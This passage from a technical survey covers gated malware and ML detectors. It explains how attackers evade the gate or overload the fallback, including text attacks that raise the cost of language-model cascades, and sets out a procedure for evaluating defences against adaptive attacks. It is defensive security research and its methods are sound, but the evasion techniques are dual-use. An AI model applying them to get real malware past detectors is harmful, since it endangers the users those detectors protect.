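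Attackers who knew more were more successful, especially if they had the signatures. The signatures stopped about 75% of attacks on the standard system when the attacker did not have them, and about 25% when the attacker did. As with SLIFER, much of the initial protection came from accidental matches with injected content, which an informed attacker can avoid. A vendor that installs its signatures on every customer's computer should plan on the lower figure.

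### Why intermediate thresholds did best

In the filtered systems, δ sets both cut-offs. The next table shows what happens to attacked malware at four scores.

| Score after the attack | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.003 | δ = 0.037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | emulated | cleared | cleared |
| 0.02 | emulated | emulated | cleared |
| 0.98 | emulated | emulated | flagged |
| 0.998 | emulated | flagged | flagged |

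A large δ widens the band of scores that the system treats as safely benign. Ponte and colleagues found that many attacks on OBV3 with the largest δ succeeded by getting files' scores into this band.

With a very small δ, attackers can rarely skip the emulator, but the system also sends it files that the tree model had correctly scored as almost certainly malicious. Nebula then makes the final decision and labels some of them benign. Ponte and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on ordinary files to this, and it probably explains the lower robustness too. The standard system avoids the problem because its tree model flags such files immediately, so the emulator can only add detections.

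This suggests using a very low cut-off for clearing files and a separate, ordinary one for flagging them. The cost calculation above also supports separate cut-offs, at 0.0033 and 0.20. The experiments do not include such a system, although it would need less emulation than a symmetric one with the same lower cut-off.

Training the last level on filtered data weakened it severely. In OBV3 with the largest δ, Nebula was trained on 3,373 logs and stopped virtually no attacks that had got past the first two levels, so the emulator added almost nothing to the system's security. For designers who can accept long training but need quick decisions, Ponte and colleagues recommend OBV1 with a δ of 0.003, which trains both models on all the data. They recommend the standard system if security matters most and users can wait several seconds per file.

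### Limits of the OBELISK tests

All the attacks targeted the signatures, a static model or both, and the team then tested the resulting files on the full system. The team did not try to change the malware's behaviour or to optimise against the final verdict. Ponte and colleagues explain that waiting for the emulator at every query would take too long. At 8.1 seconds per query, 500 queries would take 68 minutes for one file, and one attack on all 700 files would take 33 days. But an attacker may need only one file, and someone with a copy of the system could easily spend an hour on it, so the measured robustness is an upper limit.

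The results also depend on Nebula and its emulator. Better behavioural analysis would make escalation more valuable and might lower the best δ. The team left out files that the emulator could not process, which makes the last level look more reliable than it would be in practice.

The signatures may also have performed better in this test than they would against a new attack. The team collected them in April 2025, but the test malware dates from April 2022, so analysts may have written some of the rules after seeing the same malware.

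### Escalating confident files at random

With a fixed cut-off, an attacker who gets a file below δ knows it will skip the emulator. The designer can make this uncertain by also emulating a random share q of the files below δ. Nearly all ordinary files are benign, so the escalation rate rises from r to about r + q(1 − r), and the average cost rises by q(1 − r) · c_fallback. If the fallback detects a share d of attacked malware, it catches each attacked file below δ with probability qd. The chance of catching at least one of N independent files is 1 − (1 − qd)^N.

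The table uses OBELISK's costs, an initial escalation rate of 2% and d = 0.6.

| Random share q | Average time | One file caught | At least one of 100 caught | At least one of 500 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.50 s | 0.6% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.82 s | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1.22 s | 6% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Random escalation hardly protects the first victim, but it helps the defender discover a campaign. The defender can then write a signature and look for other copies. At a random escalation rate of 1%, an average of 167 files from the campaign would arrive before the fallback caught one.

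The assumption of independence favours the defence. Files from one campaign often behave alike, so the fallback may recognise all of them or none. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it recognises the whole campaign. If 1% of files are escalated at random, the chance of discovery is then 38% for 100 files, and it never exceeds 60% however many files there are. Random escalation also produces false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1%, emulating 1% of a million benign files produces about 100 false alarms, and an analyst would have to find the real attack among them.

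Random checks might deter some attackers. Suppose an attacker gains G from a successful attack and loses K from a detected one, for example because the defender learns to recognise an expensive tool. The attack is not worthwhile if the detection probability, qd, exceeds G/(G + K). If K is nine times G, this threshold is 10%, which requires a random share of about 17% and raises the average time to 1.75 seconds. An attacker who can easily produce new malware loses little from detection, so deterrence would require far more emulation. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) argues that randomised decisions should take operational limits into account, and the main limit for this design is the emulator's capacity.

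Randomness can also help an attacker who keeps trying. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who resubmits the same input and needs to succeed only once. If a randomised defence is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. They fix the random seed so that the same input always gets the same answer. A malware gate could derive its random choice from the file's contents and a secret key. But an attacker could get a new choice by changing one byte of padding, so the system should also block close variants of any file that the fallback has caught.

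Lowering the cut-off is usually a better use of emulation time than escalating files at random, as long as attackers cannot push scores down indefinitely. In the earlier invented example, reducing δ from 0.037 to 0.005 took 0.32 seconds per file and added 15 points of detection under attack. Spending the same time on escalating about 4% of files at random would catch only 2.4% of the files that skip the gate and add about 1.5 points. But if attackers can get every file below 0.005, the lower cut-off adds nothing, while random escalation still has some chance of catching them.

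## Attacks that overload the fallback

A gated detector can fail even if both of its models label every input correctly, because an attacker can increase computation and delay by making inputs look uncertain. With OBELISK's timings of 0.26 seconds for the main pathway and 8.1 seconds for an emulation, the cost formula gives these figures.

| Escalation rate | Average time per file | Emulators needed for 100 files per second |
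|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 s | 41 |
| 30% | 2.69 s | 243 |
| 100% | 8.36 s | 810 |

Overloading a malware detector's fallback is easier than evading the detector. The attacker can send harmless programs, which have no malicious function to preserve, and the detector is uncertain enough about some ordinary programs to escalate them unchanged. The gate in *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) likewise escalated 46% of unaltered test images, so an attacker who drew eight at random had a 99% chance of finding at least one that it would escalate.

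Attackers may have motives other than sabotage. A user may want the better model's answer at the provider's expense, and Montreuil and colleagues describe an attacker who steers inputs to a particular expert to increase that expert's earnings. An attacker may also want to keep the fallback busy when the real malware arrives.

### From early exits to attacked cascades

Research on these attacks began with multi-exit networks, which have small classifiers attached to several layers and stop at the first one that is confident enough. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepSloth, which slightly changes an image so that all these classifiers have low confidence. In one test, a device ran the first part of a network and sent an image to a server only if the first classifier's confidence was too low. The attack raised the share of CIFAR-10 images sent to the server from 5% to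 96%, and the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds.

Standard evasion attacks did not slow the networks down, and often made them stop sooner, because they produced confident errors. A version of DeepSloth designed to keep the labels correct almost eliminated one network's early stops, while its accuracy fell from 88% to 81%. These results assume an attacker who knows the whole network and can alter its inputs. Images prepared on a different network caused a much smaller slowdown.

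*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on cascades in which a small model answers questions about images and passes those it is unsure about to a large model. Adding the same computed border to every image sent nearly all questions to the large model, even when the operator had set the gate to pass on only a small share. The attacker needs the output probabilities of the small model or a closely related model, but not the uncertainty measure or the threshold. In one cascade meant to escalate 10% of questions, the attack raised the share of correct answers the attacker received from 74% to 90%. Liu and colleagues did not measure cost, but a gate that escalates everything instead of 10% sends the large model ten times as many questions.

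In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) added optimised text to the prompts of language-model cascades. With full access to the early models and the gate, they raised token cost by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. It is less clear that an attacker without this access could do the same. In their main transfer tests, they designed the attack to cause wrong answers, and the cost of the target cascades fell by 14% to 57% because more prompts stopped at the weaker model. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the transferred attacks as harming efficiency.

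Attackers can also use a gate to reduce accuracy. Some drone trackers save computation by skipping parts of their network, depending on the video frame. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, trained a generator of faint noise to reverse these decisions. On one benchmark, the tracker's precision, which measures how often it locates the target closely, fell from 84.3 to 16.1. Noise trained without the objective of reversing the decisions reduced precision only to 52.7, so reversing them caused much of the drop. The attacker needs access to the tracker's internals while training the generator, and a way to alter the tracker's video.

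### Why delay grows faster than the work

Gu and colleagues studied a small image model on a device that passes uncertain images to a larger model on a shared server. An attacker with full knowledge of the small model raised the share of images sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. An attacker who could see only whether the server had handled an image, which might be inferred from response times, reached 88.5%.

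The attack roughly doubled the average computation per request, from 13.9 to 28.7 milliseconds, but it increased delay much more. Gu and colleagues simulated a queue in which half of all requests came from attackers. The total number of requests stayed the same, but the load on the server rose from 63% to 100% of its capacity. For legitimate requests to the server, the 99th percentile of delay, which only the slowest 1% exceed, rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds.

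In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and varying processing times, the average wait is

W = ρ / (μ(1 − ρ)),

where μ is the number of inputs the fallback can process per second and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. For a single emulator that takes 8.1 seconds per file, the average wait is 12 seconds at 60% of capacity, 73 seconds at 90% and more than 13 minutes at 99%. Above 100%, the queue keeps growing until the system refuses files.

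Spare capacity gives some protection. When Gu and colleagues reduced total traffic from 50 to 30 requests per second, the attack multiplied the 99th-percentile delay by only 1.6, instead of about ten. A longer queue made the delay worse. The attack raised it about fivefold when the queue had room for 32 requests and twentyfold when it had room for 128, because the server accepted requests that then had to wait longer.

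The choice of main pathway also affects how much traffic an attacker needs to overload the fallback. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested fast models that screen web requests and escalate suspicious ones to a slower examination stage. If that stage can handle ten requests per second, about 200 ordinary requests per second will fill it. Against Clef, a commercial model, about ten harmless requests per second with a lot of meaningless padding are enough, because Clef escalated 97% of them. A conventional set of signature rules escalated at most 5%. Blocking all requests of that length would also block 7% of the ordinary requests in the recorded traffic.

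### Limiting the fallback's work

Attempts to remove or detect the manipulation have had little success. Gu and colleagues tested twelve ways of cleaning images before they reached the gate, including compression and added noise. Once the attacker accounted for the cleaning, the escalation rate was at least 99.8% for every method. Sun and colleagues' strongest text filter stopped about 80% of attacks but also interfered with 46% of harmless prompts. Adversarial training helped in Hong and colleagues' tests, but the networks still lost much of their saving under attack, and their accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89% to about 72%.

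Other ideas remain proposals. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs are escalated unusually often, and Sun and colleagues recommend monitoring for abnormal escalation. Liang and colleagues mention randomising the gate's decisions.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, points out that a cap on escalations has no bypass rate because it does not try to identify attacks. Harmless inputs over the limit also go without escalation, and the operator controls how much harm this does by setting the limit.

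Gu and colleagues compared caps with other limits in a simulation based on measured server times. Attackers held half of the 50 accounts and sent 25 escalations per second, first from 25 identities and then from 250. Some legitimate users were logged in and the rest were anonymous. The table gives the 99th-percentile delay in milliseconds.

| Response | Logged-in users, 25 attacking identities | Logged-in users, 250 identities | All legitimate users, 250 identities | Anonymous legitimate escalations refused, 250 identities |
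|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,736 | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Limit per source | 252 | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
| Reserved queue space for logged-in users | 886 | 886 | 878 | 1.9% |
| Priority for logged-in users | 77 | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| All three | 75 | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| All three and a cap on anonymous escalations | 72 | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

Per-source limits worked until the attackers spread their requests over more identities. Giving logged-in users priority protected them but made anonymous users wait much longer. Only the overall cap kept delays short for everyone the server accepted, but it refused half of the anonymous users' legitimate escalations, and attackers' requests still took up 59% of the server's work. In a similar simulation, the same cap with no other limits gave almost the same result, so that may be enough if the attackers are all anonymous.

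For a malware detector, these limits matter most when many customers share one emulation service. If the emulator runs on the customer's own computer, an overload slows only that computer. A vendor with a shared service could give each customer a separate emulation allowance, which would work as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts.

Any capped system also needs a default verdict for inputs that it can't escalate. Gu and colleagues return the main model's answer, which they estimate lowers accuracy for legitimate users from 89.7% to 85.5%. This default is riskier for malware. In the earlier worked example, only the fallback caught the padded file, so the same file would get through if the fallback were full. A default of "malicious" would stop it, but an attacker could then overload the fallback to get legitimate software blocked. The system could also hold the file until the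 fallback is free. Gu and colleagues tested only the first default, and not on malware.

### How an overload can prepare an evasion

Another response is to raise the gate's threshold when the fallback is busy. This makes sense for ordinary traffic, because each escalation delays the inputs behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this in its model of a system that passes questions to human experts, where the penalty for deferring depends on the queue's current state. Trust-Raw Override's moving threshold would probably react similarly, because its formula penalises overhead.

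Raising the uncertainty threshold to reduce the fallback's load is dangerous if an attacker controls that load. The attacker can fill the fallback with harmless files and send malware that avoids it, which a single file can't easily do at once. If the harmless files are the most uncertain, raising the threshold removes everything else from the queue first, including any malware.

For example, suppose a service receives 100 ordinary files per second and has 60 emulators, which can process 7.4 files per second in total. The other figures come from the earlier invented example about choosing a cut-off. With a lower cut-off of 0.005, the system escalates 6% of ordinary files and detects 39% of manipulated malware. Raising this cut-off to 0.037 reduces escalation to 2%, but also reduces detection to 24% because more of the malware skips the emulator.

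An attacker now adds five harmless files per second, all with scores close to 0.5. The gate would have to escalate 11 files per second, so the service raises its cut-off from 0.005 to 0.037. That reduces the total to seven per second, which the emulators can handle. The dashboard looks normal again, but the detection rate for manipulated malware has fallen from 39% to 24%. The table compares this with keeping the cut-off at 0.005 and clearing the excess files at random.

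| Harmless files added per second | Cut-off raised | Cut-off kept, excess cleared at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% detected | 39% detected |
| 5 | 24% detected | 26% detected |
| 7.4 | almost 0% detected | 22% detected |

At 7.4 added files per second, the attacker's files fill the emulator's capacity, and a rising cut-off clears almost all other files. If files are instead selected at random, each escalated malicious file still has a 55% chance of reaching the emulator.

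Kisielewicz and colleagues' results support the claim that a stricter gate is easier to evade. They limited how much harmless traffic the fast model could escalate, then searched for altered attacks that it would let through. The search used up to 300 queries per attack against Jev, another commercial model, and 150 against Clef. The table gives the share of attacks that got past each model, out of those it had escalated before the search.

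| Harmless traffic the model may escalate | Jev | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 26% |
| 1% | 71% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 97% |

Jev's answers varied from call to call, while Clef's did not. At the 5% limit, Jev escalated the successful requests in 60% of repeated calls. The experiment used fixed thresholds, so it shows what an attacker gains from a higher threshold but not whether a flood could raise the threshold. None of the attack studies combined an overload with an evasion.

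Until someone tests that combination, the safer choice is to leave the cut-off where it is and hold the excess files. In the example, this keeps detection at 39%, but an hour-long flood of five files per second leaves a backlog of about 12,900 files, which takes another two and a half hours to clear. Labelling the excess files malicious instead would avoid the wait but block about 7,000 ordinary files during that hour. A service that can't accept either could reserve part of its emulation capacity for each customer, so a flood from one account would delay mainly that account's own files.

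## Testing a gated defence against adaptive attackers

An attacker can get a malicious file past a gated detector by fooling either pathway, or by overloading the fallback so that a default verdict applies. An attack tuned to one of these weaknesses reveals little about the others, so a test needs several attacks and a rule for combining their results. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows.
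2. Set every threshold on ordinary files, then leave it alone.
3. Run a separate attack for each way of beating the system.
4. Confirm that the altered files still work.
5. Count a file as lost if any attack succeeds on it.
6. Look for signs that the attacks were weak, repair them and run them again.

### Rules to fix before the first attack

For malware, the attacker may apply a specified list of file transformations, such as padding and section injection, as long as the file keeps the required behaviour. A limit on the size of the change needs a practical reason, such as the largest file the detector accepts.

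*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system. A random key that selects extra files for emulation can meet both conditions. An attacker can probably work out the gate's threshold, because emulation takes seconds and the response time therefore reveals which files the gate escalated. Tests with less informed attackers, like those on OBELISK, are also useful because they show how much protection each secret provides.

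Any limit on the attacker's computing time should also be generous. The same guidelines point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

A developer who adjusts thresholds after seeing the attacks can make almost any single figure look good. For this reason, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports attack success at a fixed false-positive rate. Tests of a gated detector need to fix both the false-alarm rate of the whole system and the escalation rate on ordinary files. If the threshold changes during operation, the rule that changes it is part of the system under test, and the attacker may try to exploit it.

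### Five attacks with different aims

Let s be the main pathway's malware score for an altered file, t the fallback's score and u the uncertainty. Each pathway labels a file benign if it scores the file below 0.5, and the gate sends a file to the fallback if u is at least τ.

| Aim | What the altered file has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Confident error | s < 0.5 and u < τ |
| Fallback error | t < 0.5 and u ≥ τ |
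| Both pathways wrong | s < 0.5 and t < 0.5 |
| Overload | u ≥ τ, whatever the label |
| Evasion from outside | a benign verdict, using only the system's answers |

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) takes a similar approach to testing classifiers that can decline to answer. It uses some attacks that cause confident mistakes and others that lower confidence, and reports the worst result.

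Fooling both pathways is harder than fooling one, but a file that fools both evades detection whichever pathway the gate sends it to. The overload attack should start from benign programs as well as malware.

The attack from outside tests whatever the developer left out of the model of the system, such as a parser that crashes. It can be slow, since attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If each query led to an 8.1-second emulation, attacking a single file would take over nine days. Transfer attacks are faster but weaker. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

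### Meeting two conditions at once

For some gates, an attacker needs to meet only one condition to cause a confident error. If a two-class detector's uncertainty is one minus its top-class probability, a malicious file passes as benign without escalation when its score s is below the threshold τ. The attacker therefore only has to keep lowering s after the label flips to benign.

When uncertainty is measured separately, for example by dropout variance, the attack has to lower both s and u. Bryniarski and colleagues explain why minimising a weighted sum, s + λu, often fails. The attack may use up the allowed change by pushing the uncertainty far below the threshold while the main model still detects the file. There may also be no single λ that works throughout the search.

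Their simplest remedy is to work on one condition at a time. If the main model still detects the file, the next step lowers s; otherwise, it lowers u.

These steps can still undo each other when lowering one value raises the other. The orthogonal version therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other condition. To lower s, it moves against

∇s − [(∇s · ∇u) / ‖∇u‖²] · ∇u,

where ∇s and ∇u are the gradients, the directions in which each value rises fastest. Suppose that ∇s = (2, 1) and ∇u = (−1, 1). A small ordinary step against ∇s lowers the score by 5 units but raises the uncertainty by 1. The formula gives (1.5, 1.5) instead, and a step against that lowers the score by 4.5 units and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

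Bryniarski and colleagues used the two methods to defeat four image defences that detect attacks. One defence's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. Under the same limit on the size of the change, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time when the detector was set to reject 5% of ordinary images. When the detector was set to reject half of them, it still succeeded 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for the simpler version of the attack.

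The attack's objective must also match what counts as success. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with one detector for each image class, in which only the detector for the predicted class could reject an image. Its developers' adaptive attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and tried to fool only that class's detector, which reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

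An evaluator can sometimes avoid a joint objective, for example by choosing a benign program that the gate accepts and altering the malware until the main network's internal values for the two files match. The score and any uncertainty computed from those values should then match too. Tramèr and colleagues used this idea against a detector that checked whether a classifier's outputs for an image changed under random noise. The matched images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

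### Replacing a hard gate with a smooth one

The score of the whole system is

S = (1 − h) · s + h · t,

where h is 1 if u ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. A small change to the file usually leaves h exactly where it was, so its gradient is zero, and at the threshold itself h jumps and has no gradient. If the gate has escalated the file, the gradient of S is simply the fallback's gradient. Nothing in it indicates that lowering u would bypass the fallback.

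Evaluators can replace h with a sigmoid, h̃ = 1/(1 + e^(−k(u − τ))), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold. The constant k sets how steeply. The gradient then becomes

(1 − h̃) · ∇s + h̃ · ∇t + k · h̃(1 − h̃) · (t − s) · ∇u.

The last term is new. If the fallback detects the file and the main model doesn't, t − s is positive, and the attack can lower S by lowering the uncertainty. If only the main model detects it, t − s is negative, and the attack can lower S by raising the uncertainty, which moves the file towards escalation to the fallback.

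The padded file from the earlier worked example has a score of 0.40 and a variance of 0.06, and the threshold is 0.01. If the fallback gives the file 0.95, then with k = 50, h̃ is 0.92 and the multiplier on ∇u is 1.9, which is a strong signal. With k = 1,000, the sigmoid is so close to a hard gate that the multiplier is about 10⁻¹⁹. An evaluator should therefore start with a small k and increase it during the attack.

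The attacker uses the smooth gate only to choose the next change to a file. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends using the real system for the forward pass and the smooth version only to compute the gradient. For some defences, using the smooth version for the forward pass too made the attack either many times less effective or useless. A file counts as a success only if it gets past the real system with its hard gate.

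Tramèr and colleagues warn that smooth stand-ins work only for components that are already almost smooth. An emulator is not smooth, because changing one instruction can alter the whole behaviour log or crash the program. A boosted tree ensemble has no useful gradient either, because its score stays constant until a feature crosses a cut-off. For these components, the evaluator needs a query-based search such as GAMMA, or a neural network trained to imitate the component.

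If a defence has random components, an attack on it needs to average over the randomness at every step. One image defence blended each input with random other images. Its developers averaged the results of several finished attacks, and accuracy stayed at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in each gradient step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests fixing the random choices first, because an attack that fails even then is probably faulty.

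### Counting the files that get through

An altered file that no longer does its original harm is a failed attack. To check for this, the evaluator runs the original and altered versions in a sandbox and compares what they do. The sandbox should be separate from the emulator the fallback uses, because a program that recognises that emulator and stays idle would look broken there, even though it might work on a victim's computer.

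The evaluator then counts each file once, as lost if at least one working version gets through. The unaltered file is one of those versions. If z(a, i) is 1 when attack a succeeds on file i and 0 otherwise, the success rate over N files is

(1/N) · Σ_i max_a z(a, i).

In a hypothetical example, the system detects all 1,000 malicious files before any attack. An attack aimed only at the main model then fools it on 700. The gate sends 500 of these to the fallback, which catches 400. The attack therefore succeeds on 300 files, or 30%, because the gate did not escalate 200 and the fallback missed 100. An attack that also keeps uncertainty low succeeds on 550 files, and an attack on the fallback succeeds on 250.

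| Attack | Files lost | Not already lost to an attack above |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps uncertainty low | 550 | 550 |
| Targets the fallback | 250 | 80 |
| Plain | 300 | 10 |
| Any of the three | 640 | |

The success rate is 64%, more than twice that of the plain attack. Averaging the three attacks would give 37%. The sampling error on the 64% is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 files, and would be more than nine with 100.

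The ten files that evaded the defence only under the plain attack also show that the adaptive attacks could be stronger. An evaluator could restart the adaptive attacks from the altered versions that the plain attack found.

Even the combined rate hides differences between files. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% reveals nothing about the inputs that are easiest to attack. For malware, breaking down the results by family and by the amount of content added would show whether some files evade the detector after a few kilobytes of additions.

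### Warning signs of a weak test

When an attack rarely succeeds, the defence may be strong or the attack may be broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradients being unusable to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), provides automatic checks for several common faults in attacks.

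| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The adaptive attack is weaker than a plain one | an attacker who knows the defence can still use the plain attack | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | *Obfuscated Gradients* |
| One large step beats many small ones | the longer search is probably stuck | *Obfuscated Gradients* |
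| Random changes succeed where gradients fail | the gradients are missing errors close to the original | *Obfuscated Gradients* |
| Success stays below 100% when any change is allowed | the attacker could copy an input from the other class | *Obfuscated Gradients* |
| Doubling the number of steps raises success | the attack had not finished | *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* |
| Inputs fool the model used in the search but not the full system | the attack ignored part of the defence | Pintor and colleagues |
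| The search finds a success but returns a later failure | the attack's code keeps the last version, not the best | Pintor and colleagues |

Trust-Raw Override's evaluation shows the sign in the top row, since its adaptive attack succeeded less often than plain C&W.

For malware detectors, the evaluator should run the test with unlimited changes on feature vectors, even if the main test uses real files. An attacker who can set the feature vector freely can copy a benign program's vector, so the success rate should reach 100%. If the attacker must keep the malicious code working, they may be unable to do this, and a monotonic classifier can legitimately resist unlimited additions.

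Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the gradients on a few inputs before the full attack, then checking afterwards whether the attack's search finished and accounted for the whole defence. In one of their examples, the original attack on an image classifier with an extra class for rejected inputs stopped too early and sometimes got trapped in that class. An attack with more steps and an objective that avoided the reject class reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. A search against a gated detector could get trapped in the same way among files that the fallback always catches.

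Passing every check doesn't prove that a defence is robust, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge, because a different attack might still succeed.

### What automated attacks can do

AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with the query-based Square attack and an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. It saves the evaluator from choosing many settings by hand and, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), has become a popular benchmark.

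AutoAttack is useful for testing a single neural network but can't replace the attacks on a gate. Tramèr and colleagues note that such tools don't apply directly to many defences that detect attacks. One of AutoAttack's objectives also can't be used on a malware detector with two classes, because it divides by the difference between the highest and third-highest outputs, and such a detector has no third output.

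An attack's objective can noticeably change the measured robust accuracy. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 44.1% for one CIFAR-100 network with a standard objective and 39.0% with a sequence of two objectives, in about the same time. An attack that tried several wrong classes in turn gave 38.8% but took almost six times as long.

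AI agents can also write adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), the best agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in real research code. Current models are far more capable, so a developer should assume that attackers can get such help and include an agent among the attackers in the test.

### What to report

The report needs the same measurements for each pathway alone, to show whether the gate improves on them, and for an adversarially trained single model. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it. One image defence combined with adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 32%, while adversarial training alone reached more than 40% with the same architecture.

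The evaluator should set all systems to the same false-alarm rate and adapt the attacks to each one. The developer should publish the code, the trained models and the settings of every attack, so that others can try to do better.

The table continues the invented example. The attacks from outside and on both pathways succeed only on files that had already evaded detection in the other attacks, so the total for the gated system stays at 64%. In the overload test, the attacker supplies half of the traffic and the gate escalates all of it. The delays use OBELISK's timings and leave out queueing. A real report should measure queueing delays, including the delay for the slowest 1% of files.

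The gated system loses 30% of files to the plain attack alone, compared with 35% for the adversarially trained model. When all attacks are counted, the gated system loses 64% and the adversarially trained model 45%. Running the fallback on every file would lose only 38%, but each file would take about eight seconds.

| Measurement | Main pathway alone | Fallback alone | Gated system | Adversarially trained model |
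|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered files | 97% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| False alarms | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Success of plain attack | 70% | 32% | 30% | 35% |
| Success with low uncertainty | n/a | n/a | 55% | n/a |
| Success against the fallback | n/a | n/a | 25% | n/a |
| Success against both pathways | n/a | n/a | 12% | n/a |
| Success from outside | 50% | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| Success of any attack, per file | 78% | 38% | 64% | 45% |
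| Escalation rate, ordinary traffic | n/a | n/a | 5% | n/a |
| Escalation rate, overload attack | n/a | n/a | 53% | n/a |
| Average delay, ordinary traffic | 0.26 s | 8.1 s | 0.67 s | 0.26 s |
| Average delay, overload attack | 0.26 s | 8.1 s | 4.5 s | 0.26 s |
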